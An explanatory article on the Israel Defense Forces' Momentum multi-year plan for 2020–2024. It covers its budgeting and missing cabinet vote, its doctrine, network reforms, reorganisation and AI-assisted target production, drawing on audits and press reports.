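# The Israel Defense Forces' Momentum (Tnufa) Plan, 2020–2024

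## What the plan was and how it was paid for

Momentum (Tnufa in Hebrew) was the multi-year plan of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) for 2020–2024. Lieutenant General Aviv Kochavi, who became chief of staff in January 2019, drew it up with dozens of staff teams in his first year. It was based on a new doctrine, the Operational Concept for Victory, under which the IDF would win its next war by quickly destroying the enemy's ability to fight, above all its rockets. To do that, Kochavi wanted to link ground, air, naval, cyber and intelligence units so they could share data, and to find targets much faster, partly by using artificial intelligence. He was preparing chiefly to fight Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement and militia that Iran supports, and Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed the Gaza Strip. The plan still had more than a year to run when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

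Kochavi started carrying it out without a cabinet vote and without an agreed budget, and earlier Israeli plans had seldom survived that.

### Why a multi-year plan needs a budget agreement

An IDF multi-year plan sets out what the army will buy, build, train for and close, usually over five years, and the yearly work plans follow from it. The General Staff writes the plan, and the defence minister approves it and takes it to the Security Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that decides on national security. The cabinet's vote binds the army to goals and to a reference scenario, the possible war for which it must prepare. The ministers announced their unanimous approval of Gideon, the plan for 2016–2020, in the *Security Cabinet communique 20 April 2016*, and they told the defence minister to report on it every year. The defence ministers of those years did so only once, in 2018, according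 to *Meeting the Gideon Multi-Year Plan Objectives* (2022), an audit by the State Comptroller of Israel, who inspects the government's work.

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, sets the defence budget year by year, but a squadron of aircraft takes many years to buy. The Defence Ministry therefore also gets an "authorisation to commit", a ceiling on the contracts it may sign now and pay for later. Each such contract leaves less money free in later budgets. The State Comptroller published the ministry's estimate that existing obligations and standing needs, from disability payments to training, took up about 97 per cent of the 2016–2020 defence budget. The other 3 per cent of that NIS 349 billion (new Israeli shekels) comes to about NIS 2 billion a year. A new chief of staff has roughly that much to allocate, unless the government promises him more or he cancels existing spending.

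This is why a multi-year agreement between the defence and finance ministers matters. It lets the army sign long contracts on better terms and begin reforms that take years to produce results. The Finance Ministry told the Comptroller that such an agreement also spares it new demands for extra money every year. In *IDF Budget Uncertainty and the Momentum Plan*, the military correspondent Yaakov Lappin (2020) quotes Sasson Hadad, a former financial adviser to the chief of staff, who compared an IDF without a coordinated plan to an orchestra in which "everyone does what they want, and the noise is terrible".

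The record, though limited, supports Hadad. In *The "Tnufa" Multi-Year Plan for the IDF* (2020), Shmuel Even of the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv found that only two plans in the previous twenty years had run for at least four of their five years: Tefen (2008–2012) and Gideon. Tefen had the multi-year budget that the Brodet Committee, a state commission, recommended in 2007, and Gideon had the agreement that Defence Minister Moshe Ya'alon and Finance Minister Moshe Kahlon signed in November 2015. Other plans collapsed, some during the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s and some after the 2011 mass protests over the cost of living. Each collapse wasted money on abandoned projects and broken contracts.

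Two successes are weak evidence for a rule, though. Both plans also followed a state commission that had found the army in poor condition and asked for more money, both began early in a chief of staff's term, and the plans that failed tended to fall in bad years for the economy. The agreements may have reflected the government's willingness to fund the plans as much as they caused the plans to succeed. Gideon's agreement also left its funding open to dispute. Defence Ministry officials complained to the Comptroller that across-the-board cuts from 2019 onwards had badly damaged the agreed funding, and the Finance Ministry replied that the agreement allowed for exactly such cuts.

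### The threat analysis

Brigadier General Eran Ortal, who headed the Dado Center, where the IDF studies operational concepts, explained the reasoning behind Momentum in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Going on the Attack* (2022). By his account, the Israeli Air Force destroyed Syria's anti-aircraft missiles in Lebanon in 1982, and Syria's generals watched American air power at work in the Gulf War in 1991. Israel's opponents concluded from this that they could not survive in the open. They hid, gave up armoured warfare for light infantry that is hard to detect, fought through proxies and collected rockets and missiles that could hit Israel from a distance.

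Ortal writes that the IDF misread this. Its officers called the new enemies "asymmetric", meaning militarily inferior, and assumed that Israel's power was limited mainly by restrictions it imposed on itself. Success against armed groups in the West Bank in the early 2000s encouraged this mistake by suggesting that Lebanon and Gaza posed the same sort of problem. The planners of 2019 and 2020 dropped the word "asymmetric" and wrote instead of "rocket-based terror armies", meaning trained, networked forces with a clear idea of how to fight. Ortal sees Iran behind these forces, building bases for rocket fire around Israel's borders and extending its influence under their cover, much as Russia and China use long-range missiles to make American intervention riskier.

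If that is right, limited operations do harm. For years Israel had answered rocket fire with short campaigns meant to restore deterrence. Ortal argues that each campaign inoculated the enemy, exposing Hamas or Hezbollah to a small dose of Israeli power that it survived, and so convincing it that its method worked. The rocket counts in Jean-Loup Samaan's *'Decisive Victory' and Israel's Quest for a New Military Strategy* (2023) fit this argument fairly well. Armed groups in Gaza fired about 29 rockets a day in the round of 2008, 188 in 2012, 80 in 2014 and 391 in Guardian of the Walls, the 11-day operation of May 2021. The rise is uneven, though, and Hamas might have armed itself just as fast without the Israeli operations.

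Between 1948 and 1973 the IDF beat Arab armies by driving into their territory and threatening to encircle them, which made them collapse or withdraw. Ortal argues that a force that exists to keep firing into Israel will not necessarily collapse when it loses ground. He also denies that intelligence and stand-off fire (strikes from a distance, mostly by aircraft, missiles and artillery) can stop the rockets on their own. He concludes that the IDF has to destroy the enemy's capabilities themselves, starting with its means of fire. Victory in this sense has to be fairly quick and indisputable, with acceptable losses among Israel's soldiers and civilians.

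How does one destroy an enemy whose main strength is that nobody can find him? Ortal's answer is that he gives himself away when he shoots. Ground manoeuvre, meaning the movement of troops into enemy territory, also forces defenders to act, and their actions give off signals that sensors can pick up. The attacking force therefore needs its own drones, radars and data links, so that it can locate a launcher and hit it before the crew disappears. Three principles follow:

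- **Multi-domain:** land, air, cyber, electronic and intelligence means work under one command towards one mission, at the level of the fighting unit.
- **The "smart suit":** the IDF keeps its existing force and lays a network of sensors and shared databases over it, as a city might add sensors to streets it already has.
- **Negating capabilities:** commanders aim at the enemy's ability to fight, and at its fire above all, more than at territory.

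The argument for the smart suit was also financial. Adding a layer to the existing army would let it change without the ruinous cost of replacing it, although Ortal grants that the layer "is not cheap".

Some Israeli experts were unimpressed. Gabi Siboni, a reserve colonel, told Samaan that the reform was a "PR stunt, no more", because changes of this kind take years if not decades. Eado Hecht, an instructor at the IDF's staff college, saw it as more marketing than doctrine. Samaan has two more basic objections. A quick, decisive victory requires knowing where the launchers and tunnels are, and Israel was still struggling to locate those of Hamas and Hezbollah. It also requires Israel to decide when a war starts and stops, but in the earlier rounds with Hamas the IDF had reacted to an attack and then finished without a clear result. Ortal partly answers the first objection, since contact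 on the ground is supposed to produce the missing intelligence, but he doesn't answer the second.

### The price and the quarrel over it

The IDF never published what Momentum would cost. The figure in circulation was about NIS 4 billion extra a year, which Even attributes to press reports of what IDF officials had said. The newspaper Globes, in *Chief of Staff launches plan for "more lethal" IDF* (2020), traced it to the National Security Concept 2030, a paper in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu foresaw NIS 40 billion over a decade. The IDF called the sum reasonable and said that Momentum and the concept overlapped a great deal. The figure is therefore only a rough indication of the plan's cost. It would have added about 5.5 per cent to the 2019 gross defence budget of about NIS 73 billion, which included American aid, or a little over 7 per cent to the net budget of NIS 55.3 billion,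 which excluded it.

The Finance Ministry wanted to bring a growing deficit under control. Globes reported in *Treasury demands compulsory military service cut* (2019) that its officials accepted that the defence budget would have to rise, but wanted the IDF to find as much of the increase as possible through savings. They could use the promise of another five-year budget as leverage. Their main demand was shorter conscription for men: 24 months for soldiers the army could spare, and 28 for those it wanted to keep, with proper pay in the last four. The law then required 32 months, falling to 30 for men who enlisted from July 2020. The ministry relied on a study by Joseph Zeira, who found that each month cut from service would add 0.1 per cent to Israel's GDP, or NIS 1.3 billion a year.

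The ministry also wanted to reduce spending on the pensions of career soldiers, who retire early enough to begin second careers. It proposed deducting up to a third of the pension of those who then worked in the public sector, saving NIS 250 million a year. By February 2020 it was also demanding cuts to the supplements that IDF retirees receive on top of their pensions, which it valued at NIS 800 million. Together the two measures would have covered about a quarter of the NIS 4 billion. The estimated gain from shorter service was much larger, but it was growth in the whole economy, only part of which the state would collect as tax.

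The army argued that the threats had changed and that it could not wait for Israeli politics. Even points out that when the cabinet approved Gideon in 2016, the civil war in Syria still occupied Iran, Syria and Hezbollah, and the nuclear agreement with Iran was in force. Neither was true by 2019, and Hezbollah was working on precision rockets. Officers opposed shorter service because they expected it to harm readiness. In the Globes article *IDF's future vision mired in budgetary uncertainty* (2019), a senior defence official warned that what did not happen in 2020 might not happen in 2021 or 2022 either, because by then the threats would have changed again.

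In *Planning and Control of the Ministry of Defense's Budget Authorization to Commit* (2024), the State Comptroller of Israel reported that the Defence Ministry used on average only 73 per cent of its authority to sign long-term contracts between 2017 and 2022. Finance officials told the Comptroller that the authorisation could therefore be reduced without harm. Defence officials answered that they held out for good terms and did not sign contracts merely to use up the authorisation. The finding is weaker evidence against the army than it appears, because the authorisation lets the ministry sign contracts but does not provide the cash to pay for them. At the end of 2022 the ministry owed Israel's large arms makers NIS 330 million in overdue payments.

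### A launch without a cabinet vote

Kochavi decided to end Gideon a year early, in 2019, so that Momentum could begin in 2020. He hoped the cabinet would approve the new plan in July 2019, but by then the Knesset had dissolved itself and Israel was heading for a second election within the year. Globes reported that October that if no government was formed, the state would run on one-twelfth of the 2019 budget each month, and the IDF would spend 2020 without Momentum.

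On 25 December 2019, Kochavi told a conference that the plan had in practice "already gone into effect", because Israel's enemies were not waiting for its politicians. Defence Minister Naftali Bennett approved the plan on 26 January 2020. Heller reported in *Bennett Approves IDF's "Momentum" Plan* (2020) that there was an agreement with the Finance Ministry on about NIS 2 billion in extra funding over two years. He expected the Security Cabinet to approve the plan at its next meeting, but the government postponed the discussion until after the next election.

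Kochavi still presented the plan to the public on 13 February 2020. "The threats won't wait for us; we're getting underway," he said. Israel had no approved state budget for the year, and Globes reported that official budget talks with the Finance Ministry had not begun, which is hard to reconcile with Heller's account of an agreement. The Finance Ministry's accountant general, Rony Hizkiyahu, could not release the NIS 2 billion without a Security Cabinet decision. Any money he did release would have to come from other ministries' budgets, because the law capped the temporary budget at NIS 402 billion. Bennett's signature therefore let Kochavi reallocate existing resources but gave him little new money.

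The pandemic reached Israel in the same weeks. In July the Bank of Israel expected the economy to shrink by 6 per cent in 2020, and the ministries of health, welfare and education now had strong claims on the budget. Kochavi had warned in June of a "security paradox", in which people come to believe they need less of an army because the army keeps things quiet. On 22 July Netanyahu ordered officials to find NIS 3.3 billion for defence. His office said the money was for the IDF's regular operations, the barrier along the Gaza Strip and other urgent needs, but did not mention Momentum.

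### How the IDF paid for the start

Much of the early money came from inside the army. Kochavi said in January 2021 that the IDF had moved NIS 3 billion within the year's budget to carry out the plan, according to Even and Hadad in INSS's *The Defense Budget for 2021* (2021). The IDF closed older units to free funds and set a savings target of NIS 10 billion for 2021–2025. The NIS 3 billion moved in one year exceeds the roughly NIS 2 billion left free in the Defence Ministry's estimate for the Gideon years, so Kochavi probably cut into spending that the ministry had classed as committed. It is not known what he gave up, and Even thought that the cabinet had never discussed it. Self-financing thus let a general decide which risks to accept, although such decisions belong to ministers.

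The other source was the United States, which gives Israel $3.8 billion in military aid a year under an agreement for 2019–2028. The aid pays for most of the IDF's new weapons, and Israel's elections could not interrupt it. But Israel must spend most of it in the United States, and the part it may convert into shekels was set to shrink from $815 million in 2019 to $795 million in 2021 and to nothing by 2028. The aid was therefore better suited to buying American aircraft and munitions than Israeli equipment.

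On 7 February 2021 the cabinet approved $9 billion of purchases, including a fighter squadron and refuelling aircraft, in an ad hoc step described in Lappin's *Israeli cabinet approves USD9 bn in new acquisitions*. The package cost more than the aid then available, so ministers also had to approve a financing arrangement. The Comptroller's office found in its 2024 report that the defence establishment had assigned practically all the aid up to 2028 and had signed contracts for two thirds of it.

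The supplements of 2020 and 2021 kept the budget level. Newspapers reported an extra NIS 3 billion for 2020, which returned the defence budget to its 2019 level, and Even and Hadad concluded that the pandemic had led to neither a real cut nor a real increase. The government accounts reproduced by the Comptroller are consistent with this. In those accounts, wages and pensions, defence purchases, and payments to disabled veterans and bereaved families add up to NIS 71.8 billion in 2019 and NIS 72.0 billion in 2020. Momentum's first year therefore cost about as much as Gideon's last year, without the extra 5.5 per cent.

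### The late budget and the missing vote

The IDF presented Momentum to the Security Cabinet in November 2020. It told the ministers that Gideon's reference scenario was still binding for that year, so for a time the IDF was answerable to Gideon while carrying out Momentum. The ministers discussed Momentum again in February 2021, and one complained that the first presentation had skipped over the gaps Gideon had left. When the Comptroller finished his audit in June 2021, the ministers had still not approved the plan, and the two ministries had not agreed on a multi-year budget. He attributed this to the repeated elections and the lack of a state budget.

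In July 2021, under Bennett's new government, the defence and finance ministries agreed on a defence budget of NIS 58 billion for 2022, evidently excluding American aid. Defence Minister Benny Gantz said that the sum would let the IDF carry out Momentum. The ministries left the length of conscription for a later decision, Israel Hayom reported in *Government agrees on increased defense budget for 2022* (2021). Hadad was less positive in JNS's *New IDF defense budget doesn't mark end of struggle over military funds* (2021). He said that the defence ministry had received NIS 2–3 billion less than it requested and that nothing covered 2023 and 2024. He expected every project to go ahead, but some on a smaller scale. On 5 November 2021, nearly two years into Momentum, the Knesset completed its vote on the state budget, Israel's first in three years, passing it by 59 to 56.

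The Security Cabinet may have approved the plan later, but no public record of such a vote has come to light. The ministers had announced their approval of Gideon on the day they gave it, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that they never voted on Momentum. However, the Security Cabinet meets in private and does not publish all its decisions.

The two ministries eventually agreed on a multi-year budget in June 2023, according to the Comptroller. The Jerusalem Post, reporting a joint announcement by the prime minister, the two ministers and the chief of staff, called the multi-year plan the first since 2015. Kochavi had left office five months earlier, and Momentum had eighteen months left to run.

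## Connecting and reorganising the army

Kochavi could reorganise much of the army without waiting for a budget. He told his senior officers in February 2020 that Momentum was "not just a matter of money", and the IDF intended to go ahead with whatever it could already afford (Gross, 2020, *The IDF's new plan*). Over the next three years he began to connect the services' separate computer networks, tested a new kind of combat unit, rearranged the General Staff and closed units he considered outdated.

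### A layer over the existing army

War could come at any point in the five years, so the IDF could not take its brigades out of service and rebuild them. In his Jerusalem Strategic Tribune article, Ortal compares this problem to fixing a clock while it is still ticking. His solution was to lay a "smart suit", a network of sensors and shared data, over the existing army. Ground units would get their own squadrons of drones, and software would pick out from the pooled data what a commander needed.

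The multi-domain principle concerns who controls these means. Traditionally, a battalion that wanted an air strike, jamming or fresh intelligence had to ask another part of the IDF. Ortal wanted battalion commanders to control some of each themselves, while the air force and Military Intelligence kept their specialised work. He expected the enemy to find it harder to adapt to several kinds of pressure at once. For example, a rocket crew that stays indoors to avoid drones may still use a radio, and a unit with its own electronic sensors may pick up the signal.

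The two principles are harder to combine than Ortal suggests. Thousands of users can share one network, so each additional user costs little. But the IDF has to buy more drones and jammers, and train more people to operate them, for every battalion that gets its own.

### The Digital Transformation Administration

For years the air force, the navy and the ground forces each ran their own data networks. Colonel Eli Birenbaum, who headed the architecture department of the IDF's Digital Transformation Administration, told C4ISRNET in 2021 that nobody had looked at the army as a whole and asked how the services could combine what they had. Command-and-control units kept separate map databases. Border sensors collected a great deal of data, most of which the IDF neither stored nor combined with data from other sources.

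The IDF's difficulty in connecting its forces predated Kochavi's plan. Nati Cohen, a former head of communications in the IDF, traced the effort to solve it to the 2006 Lebanon war, when the air force and intelligence units used data well but could not connect to the troops on the ground. The ground forces had better connections by 2010, but the services' systems came from different companies and still did not work together.

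Kochavi set up the administration in 2019, inside the C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate, which builds and protects the IDF's networks. (C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence.) Birenbaum's job was to make new systems work together. He checked that each project followed common standards, including those for maps, and that its software could run on a shared cloud. Military Intelligence set up a single map database for the whole IDF.

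The administration's best-known project, the "Operational Internet", lets developers put applications on the military cloud for every branch to use, much like apps on a phone. Birenbaum explained in JNS's *IDF is undergoing a digital transformation* that a company commander in a village and a brigade commander at headquarters would see the same data, including live drone video. The network also takes in older systems, such as the one the arms company Elbit Systems built to link ground units. Because a tank has no room for a data centre, Birenbaum's department planned small processors that would handle data from nearby sensors and use the central cloud for the rest.

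### From tens of minutes to seconds

The most specific result the IDF has claimed is a shorter sensor-to-shooter time, the time between detecting a target and passing it to a unit that can strike it. Birenbaum told JNS that ground troops used to need tens of minutes to pass a target to an aircraft because the message went through a whole chain of command, and that the IDF had cut this to seconds within a year.

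To see why that would matter, suppose a crew exposes its rocket launcher for three minutes (the numbers here are invented). If the data take 20 minutes to reach an aircraft, the launcher will have been gone for 17 minutes. If they take 30 seconds, two and a half minutes remain for somebody to check the target and approve the attack, and for the weapon to get there. If checking and approval take two minutes, only an aircraft or gun that is already close can strike in the remaining 30 seconds.

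Birenbaum said that once the air force had the target, "physics" alone determined how long the bomb would take. His statement leaves out the approval that a person apparently still had to give. A picture the IDF supplied for the same article shows a screen with a green button marked "approve attack".

Birenbaum's figure calls for some caution because he worked for the body that built the network and did not say how often, or in what conditions, his colleagues had measured it. Cohen told C4ISRNET that seeking out targets had once taken days and now took several hours. This is much slower than Birenbaum's figure but compatible with it, because Cohen was describing the search for a target and Birenbaum was describing sending it over the network. A fast network helps only against a launcher that somebody has already seen, which is why Ortal wanted troops and sensors close to the enemy.

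The IDF also wanted to automate the choice of weapon. With Fire Weaver, a system made by the Israeli company Rafael, a soldier marks a target through binoculars and a tank elsewhere can fire at it within seconds. Birenbaum wanted to add helicopters and ships. In what he called a "firepower tender", the system first confirms the target, and the network then picks the tank, helicopter or field unit best placed to hit it. He thought changing the people would be harder than changing the algorithms. He said that a battalion commander advised by a machine to turn left or right must first understand why he should trust it.

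### The Ghost unit

The IDF tested the multi-domain principle in a new Multi-Dimensional Unit, announced at the start of 2020 and usually known as Ghost (Refaim in Hebrew). Janes reported that the IDF wanted to give a small force tactical capabilities that otherwise only a division had. It planned to draw the unit's soldiers from the elite combat engineers of Yahalom, the reconnaissance units of the Armored Corps and the Golani infantry, the Paratroopers Brigade and the C4I Corps. Samaan also lists artillery, air force, drone and cyber personnel, and repeats a description of the unit as having a battalion's manpower and a division's firepower. Its soldiers were also to try out new equipment and tactics for the rest of the army.

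Accounts differ on whether the unit saw combat in its early years. C4ISRNET reported in July 2021 that it had used drone swarms and AI in Guardian of the Walls that May. Samaan wrote two years later that it had taken part only in exercises and had not yet fought.

Samaan doubts that the IDF can easily copy the unit. Ground, air and cyber specialists have to work together far more closely than most armies manage, and the American experience suggests that this takes years, if not a generation. Junior commanders also have to make decisions that their superiors used to make, which is politically risky. An officer might destroy a building for good tactical reasons and leave ministers to face the outcry over dead civilians. Even if the unit did well, the IDF would learn little about how an ordinary battalion would do, because the unit's soldiers are hand-picked and few others have its equipment.

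Changing officer training was a cheaper way to spread the idea. Lappin's *IDF rolls out multi-dimensional concept into officer training* describes a three-month programme that the IDF added to its eight-month course for company commanders moving to more senior posts. The programme brought together officers from different corps who would not otherwise have met. This could teach them to ask each other for help, but it would not give their units drones or jammers.

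### Splitting the Planning Directorate

Kochavi also reorganised the General Staff. The Planning Directorate had handled both strategy and decisions about what the army would buy and build. Under Momentum, he divided this work between two major generals. One took over force design, including projects shared by several branches and the development of new combat methods. The other took over strategy, relations with foreign armies and a new headquarters dealing with Iran. IDF spokesman Hidai Zilberman explained in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to make changes to General Staff as part of Momentum Plan* that the army wanted someone to think only about Iran.

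Newspapers disagreed about where the Iran directorate came from. According to Israel Hayom's *New IDF multi-year work plan introduces 'Iran Directorate'*, the IDF "rebranded" its Depth Corps, a headquarters for operations far inside enemy territory. Zilberman said that the Depth Corps would stay as it was, under a general who would also run the military colleges. Assaf Orion and Udi Dekel, two former heads of the IDF's Strategic Division, explain in INSS's *The Planning Directorate in “Momentum”* that Kochavi needed a major general's post for the new directorate. He took it from the Depth Corps by making command of the corps a second job for the head of the colleges. The directorate's staff came mainly from the Planning Directorate. Israel Hayom probably mistook the transfer of the post for a conversion of the whole corps.

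Some newspapers also wrote of an "Iran Command", but Orion and Dekel pointed out that the new general would plan and coordinate, not command forces in war. They warned that the split could hinder officers who need to work closely together, those who define the wars the army must prepare for and those who write its purchasing plans, because barriers between departments tend to rise when they answer to different generals. The new head of strategy would also lack the say over resources that had given the heads of the old directorate much of their influence.

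JNS reported that the directorate began work in June 2020 under Major General Tal Kelman. It soon became the Strategy and Third-Circle Directorate, "third circle" being the IDF's term for distant countries such as Iran. According to The Times of Israel, Eyal Zamir closed it in March 2025, within weeks of becoming chief of staff, and returned its units to the Planning Directorate.

### A new division and fewer tanks

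Kochavi planned a new infantry division, the 99th, for ground manoeuvre. Gross reported that it would include the Kfir Brigade, which until then had mainly fought armed Palestinian groups in the West Bank. Turning Kfir into a full infantry brigade, able to fight on any front, would take at least three years, hundreds more soldiers and new anti-tank missiles. According to the Israel National News page *Armored Forces*, the division was established in August 2020 and would specialise in fortified and complex areas, with infantry, commandos, tanks and the Ghost unit. Samaan, however, expected Ghost to join the 98th Division.

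The IDF cut older units at the same time. Gross wrote that it would close an entire armoured brigade with outdated vehicles, retire some ageing tanks and replace two squadrons of old aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF appoints general to lead new Iran Command as threat escalates* and Middle East Forum's *Israel Rolls Out New Wartime Plan to Reform Armed Forces* mention only one tank battalion and one squadron. The Middle East Forum article lists the Merkava Mark III among the tanks to be retired. The Post's figures are for the coming year, so they may describe the first part of the same cuts.

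The best-documented closure is that of the air force's 117th "First Jet" Squadron, which flew F-16s from the Ramat David base. The air force closed it on 30 September 2020, after 67 years, to free resources for the F-35 stealth fighter, and kept at least eight other F-16 squadrons (Gross, 2020, *IDF closes fighter jet squadron, ending 67 years of operations*). The IDF also closed the reserve 340th Armoured Division that month, but it is unclear whether this was part of Momentum's tank cuts.

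The State Comptroller of Israel's *Aspects of Building Up of the Force of the Armored Corps* (2023) confirms that the IDF shut down tank units under Momentum, but does not name them. A Knesset subcommittee allowed only parts of the audit to be published, for security reasons. The Comptroller found that the IDF began changing the size of its tank force in 2020 before the defence minister had presented the change to the Security Cabinet, in breach of the Reserve Service Law. Ministers saw the new figures that November, after the change, and nobody asked them to approve it. From 2016 to 2022, defence ministers also failed to give the government the legally required annual report on the readiness of the reserves, including the tank units. The ministers were therefore badly placed to judge whether the army could spare the tanks, a question that became much more pressing after October 2023.

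The IDF has since begun to add tanks again. In October 2026 it was reviving a tank unit 23 years after closing it, according to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Israel unveils new IDF ‘Space Force’ to prepare for warfare beyond Earth*. The unit was closed long before Momentum began.

### What the auditors found

In February 2023 the State Comptroller of Israel also published *A Specific Plan for Building Up of Force*, an audit of new weapons and communications based on fieldwork done between July 2021 and June 2022. It covers a programme that Kochavi started in January 2019 and that Momentum later expanded. The programme's total budget was some hundreds of millions of shekels, while the IDF had hoped for about NIS 4 billion extra a year for Momentum. The findings therefore apply only to one early part of the reform.

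The communications projects mostly went according to plan, although some parts came only in 2020 and 2021. The ministry also bought most of the other weapons in the planned quantities, and all but two types arrived on time. The problems were in development, where a system that the Comptroller calls "Weapon-D" was about a year and a half behind its milestones. The committee supervising it was supposed to meet every six months but held its second meeting about 18 months after its first. Its later summaries left out the original delivery dates and the accumulated delay, so senior officers who relied on them could not have seen how late the project was.

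For "Weapon-A", the Planning Directorate approved talks with the manufacturer in March 2019. The IDF's approving bodies did not agree to the weapon itself until April and May, and the technical documents on which such talks should be based were not ready until May. The ministry had therefore chosen its supplier weeks before it settled what it wanted to buy. The weapon also depended on a component from another company, but the committee did not invite that company to its meetings, even when problems arose in connecting the two products.

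These results give only slight support to Ortal's idea that adding a network is easier than replacing weapons. The programme was small, and although a communications system arrived on time, that does not show that it works in battle.

### The AI strategy and the bodies that followed

In 2022 the IDF presented a strategy for data and AI at a conference at Tel Aviv University. A senior officer told C4ISRNET that it was the army's first AI plan to cover all its branches and commands. The IDF released an unclassified version to discuss with companies, universities and foreign partners, and gave the work to a new central AI department. *Military Artificial Intelligence and Israel's National Security* (2022), published by the Singapore research school RSIS, describes the strategy, along with the Operational Concept for Victory and Momentum, as an expression of how Israel expected AI to change war.

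The strategy built on the "smart suit". Algorithms would combine data from air, land and sea into a single picture for all forces, then simplify it for each user. The officer explained that a soldier at the front can do nothing with 1,000 points of interest, whereas the General Staff has experts to interpret them. Software would prepare the data while people supervised and made the decisions, though the officer would not predict whether this division of work would last.

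He also said that the IDF kept low collateral damage "as a constant" and needed advanced algorithms to do much more within that limit. Faster targeting need not increase the total harm to civilians if the IDF holds that total steady, but if it holds steady only the harm from each strike, the total rises with the number of strikes.

Responsibility for AI has moved several times since then. At the end of 2024, the Defence Ministry opened an AI and Autonomy Administration within its research and development directorate to lead work on AI and autonomous systems for all branches. Zamir initiated it when he was the ministry's director general. In the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025), he called it the ministry's first new administration in over two decades.

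In December 2025 the IDF created an AI division, Bina, inside the C4I directorate. Calcalist's *IDF unveils new AI command* reported that Bina absorbed the software unit Mamram, an AI centre of excellence and several other bodies. The IDF also dissolved Lotem, the older technology unit. Israel National News reported that the division would lead the army's digital transformation, the task for which Kochavi had set up his administration in 2019. One of the directorate's new systems transcribes radio traffic live and stores it in a searchable database, so a brigade commander can look for an answer there without waiting for a report. Fabian's *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate* adds that the division has a unit made up entirely of reservists. During the war, reservists from technology companies had solved problems that serving soldiers had worked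 on for months.

In September 2026, Zamir announced another body, a branch for unmanned systems and AI that would oversee robots on land, at sea and in the air. He expected to inaugurate it by early December, according to Calcalist's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare*. The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION* describes the work as part of Hoshen, the IDF's current multi-year plan. The ministry's administration, the C4I directorate's division and the new branch all have a role in military AI, so someone will again have to ensure that separate organisations build systems that work together.

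## Producing targets faster with AI

The IDF's new network could pass a target to an aircraft in seconds, but only after someone had found the target. An army that plans to win by quickly destroying the enemy's capabilities has to know where thousands of launchers, depots and command posts are. *The Road to the Intelligence Failure*, an article in the IDF's journal Maarachot, describes a plan to strike thousands of targets a day from the opening of a war. The air force built up the capacity to hit 3,000 a day, a rate that would exhaust a bank of 6,000 targets in two days.

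In Gaza the IDF had run short of targets at much lower rates. Intelligence officers filled the target bank in peacetime, and the air force hit the best targets in the first days of fighting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023). Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, then moved many of their people and weapons. Rocket crews revealed their positions when they fired, but finding a commander's new hiding place required new intelligence. *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, gives this shortage as the reason the IDF created the Targets Directorate in 2019.

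### From raw data to a strike

Accounts by the IDF and by journalists agree on the main steps by which a piece of data becomes a strike:

1. Drones, F-35s, satellites, underground seismic monitors and intercepted communications supply the raw data.
2. The IDF combines the data in a shared store. The Washington Post, in an investigation of December 2024, described one that intelligence officers call "the pool".
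3. Algorithms search the data and recommend places or people to look at. One program went through thousands of satellite pictures looking for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits.
4. An analyst checks the recommendation against its sources and decides whether it meets the legal definition of a military target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve it.
5. A commander decides whether to strike, after hearing legal advice and weighing the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians.
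6. Planners choose the weapon and any warnings, somebody checks that the target is still there, and an aircraft, ship or gun attacks it.
7. Analysts assess the damage. They can be wrong, as with the Hamas tunnels that the IDF believed it had destroyed in 2021.

AI mainly speeds up combining the data and picking out candidate targets. A former military leader told the Post that image recognition had cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Bob reported in *Inside the IDF's Intelligence Target Bank Headquarters* that the IDF could confirm a new target in three minutes instead of 24 hours. Software also helps estimate how many civilians are nearby and match targets with munitions.

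Yossi Sariel, who took command of the signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, in February 2021, had written a book in which he hoped AI would "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in target production. But AI does not make the lawyers and analysts who check its output think faster. Once the automated work takes minutes, their checks account for most of the remaining delay, and a commander in a hurry will press them first.

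### The Targets Directorate and its software

Kochavi ordered the directorate's creation when he became chief of staff. Its targeting centre opened in 2019 and worked on Gaza first. Israel National News reported that Military Intelligence would use machine learning there to find targets. The directorate predates Momentum, which began in 2020, but both served the same doctrine. The directorate employed hundreds of officers and soldiers. Bob put their average age at 24 or 25 and described a three-month targeting course.

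The directorate depended on the army-wide data sharing that Kochavi wanted. *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), published by JINSA, an American group that promotes military cooperation with Israel, describes how Military Intelligence moved its sources to a single platform and disbanded some units that resisted.

Gospel has the best-documented link to the directorate. Unit 8200 developed it, and one of its earliest public mentions is an innovation award it won in 2020, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023). The IDF first used Gospel in an operation in 2021 and stated in November 2023 that the directorate was using it. Gospel therefore came into service during Momentum, but no public document shows that the plan funded it. Unit 8200 had also been experimenting with data science since about 2014.

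There is less evidence about the other systems. According to the Post, the IDF developed Lavender in 2020. The system scores how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. The public learned of it only in April 2024, from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024). Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular building. It also became known through reporting on the Gaza war, and its connection to Momentum is unknown.

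How much Gospel does by itself is also disputed. In the RUSI commentary, Noah Sylvia doubts that it produces finished targets. He thinks it more likely that software finds patterns in the data and people build targets from them. JINSA reported in 2021 that the IDF had kept no records of the candidates that analysts examined and rejected, so it could not train its algorithms on what is *not* a target. For example, in a hypothetical case, software trained without those records may learn that rocket crews use a certain fabric but not that farmers use it too.

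### What Kochavi's figures measure

Kochavi gave his best-known figures after he retired, in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, but that in Guardian of the Walls the directorate's "machine" produced 100 new ones a day, and the IDF attacked half of them. A hundred targets a day is 730 times the old rate.

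This compares a war with quiet years. There are more targets to find in a war, with or without AI, because enemy crews fire and commanders move. JINSA reported that Israeli aircraft, drones and tanks collected data as they fought, and that the IDF found several hundred new targets within days.

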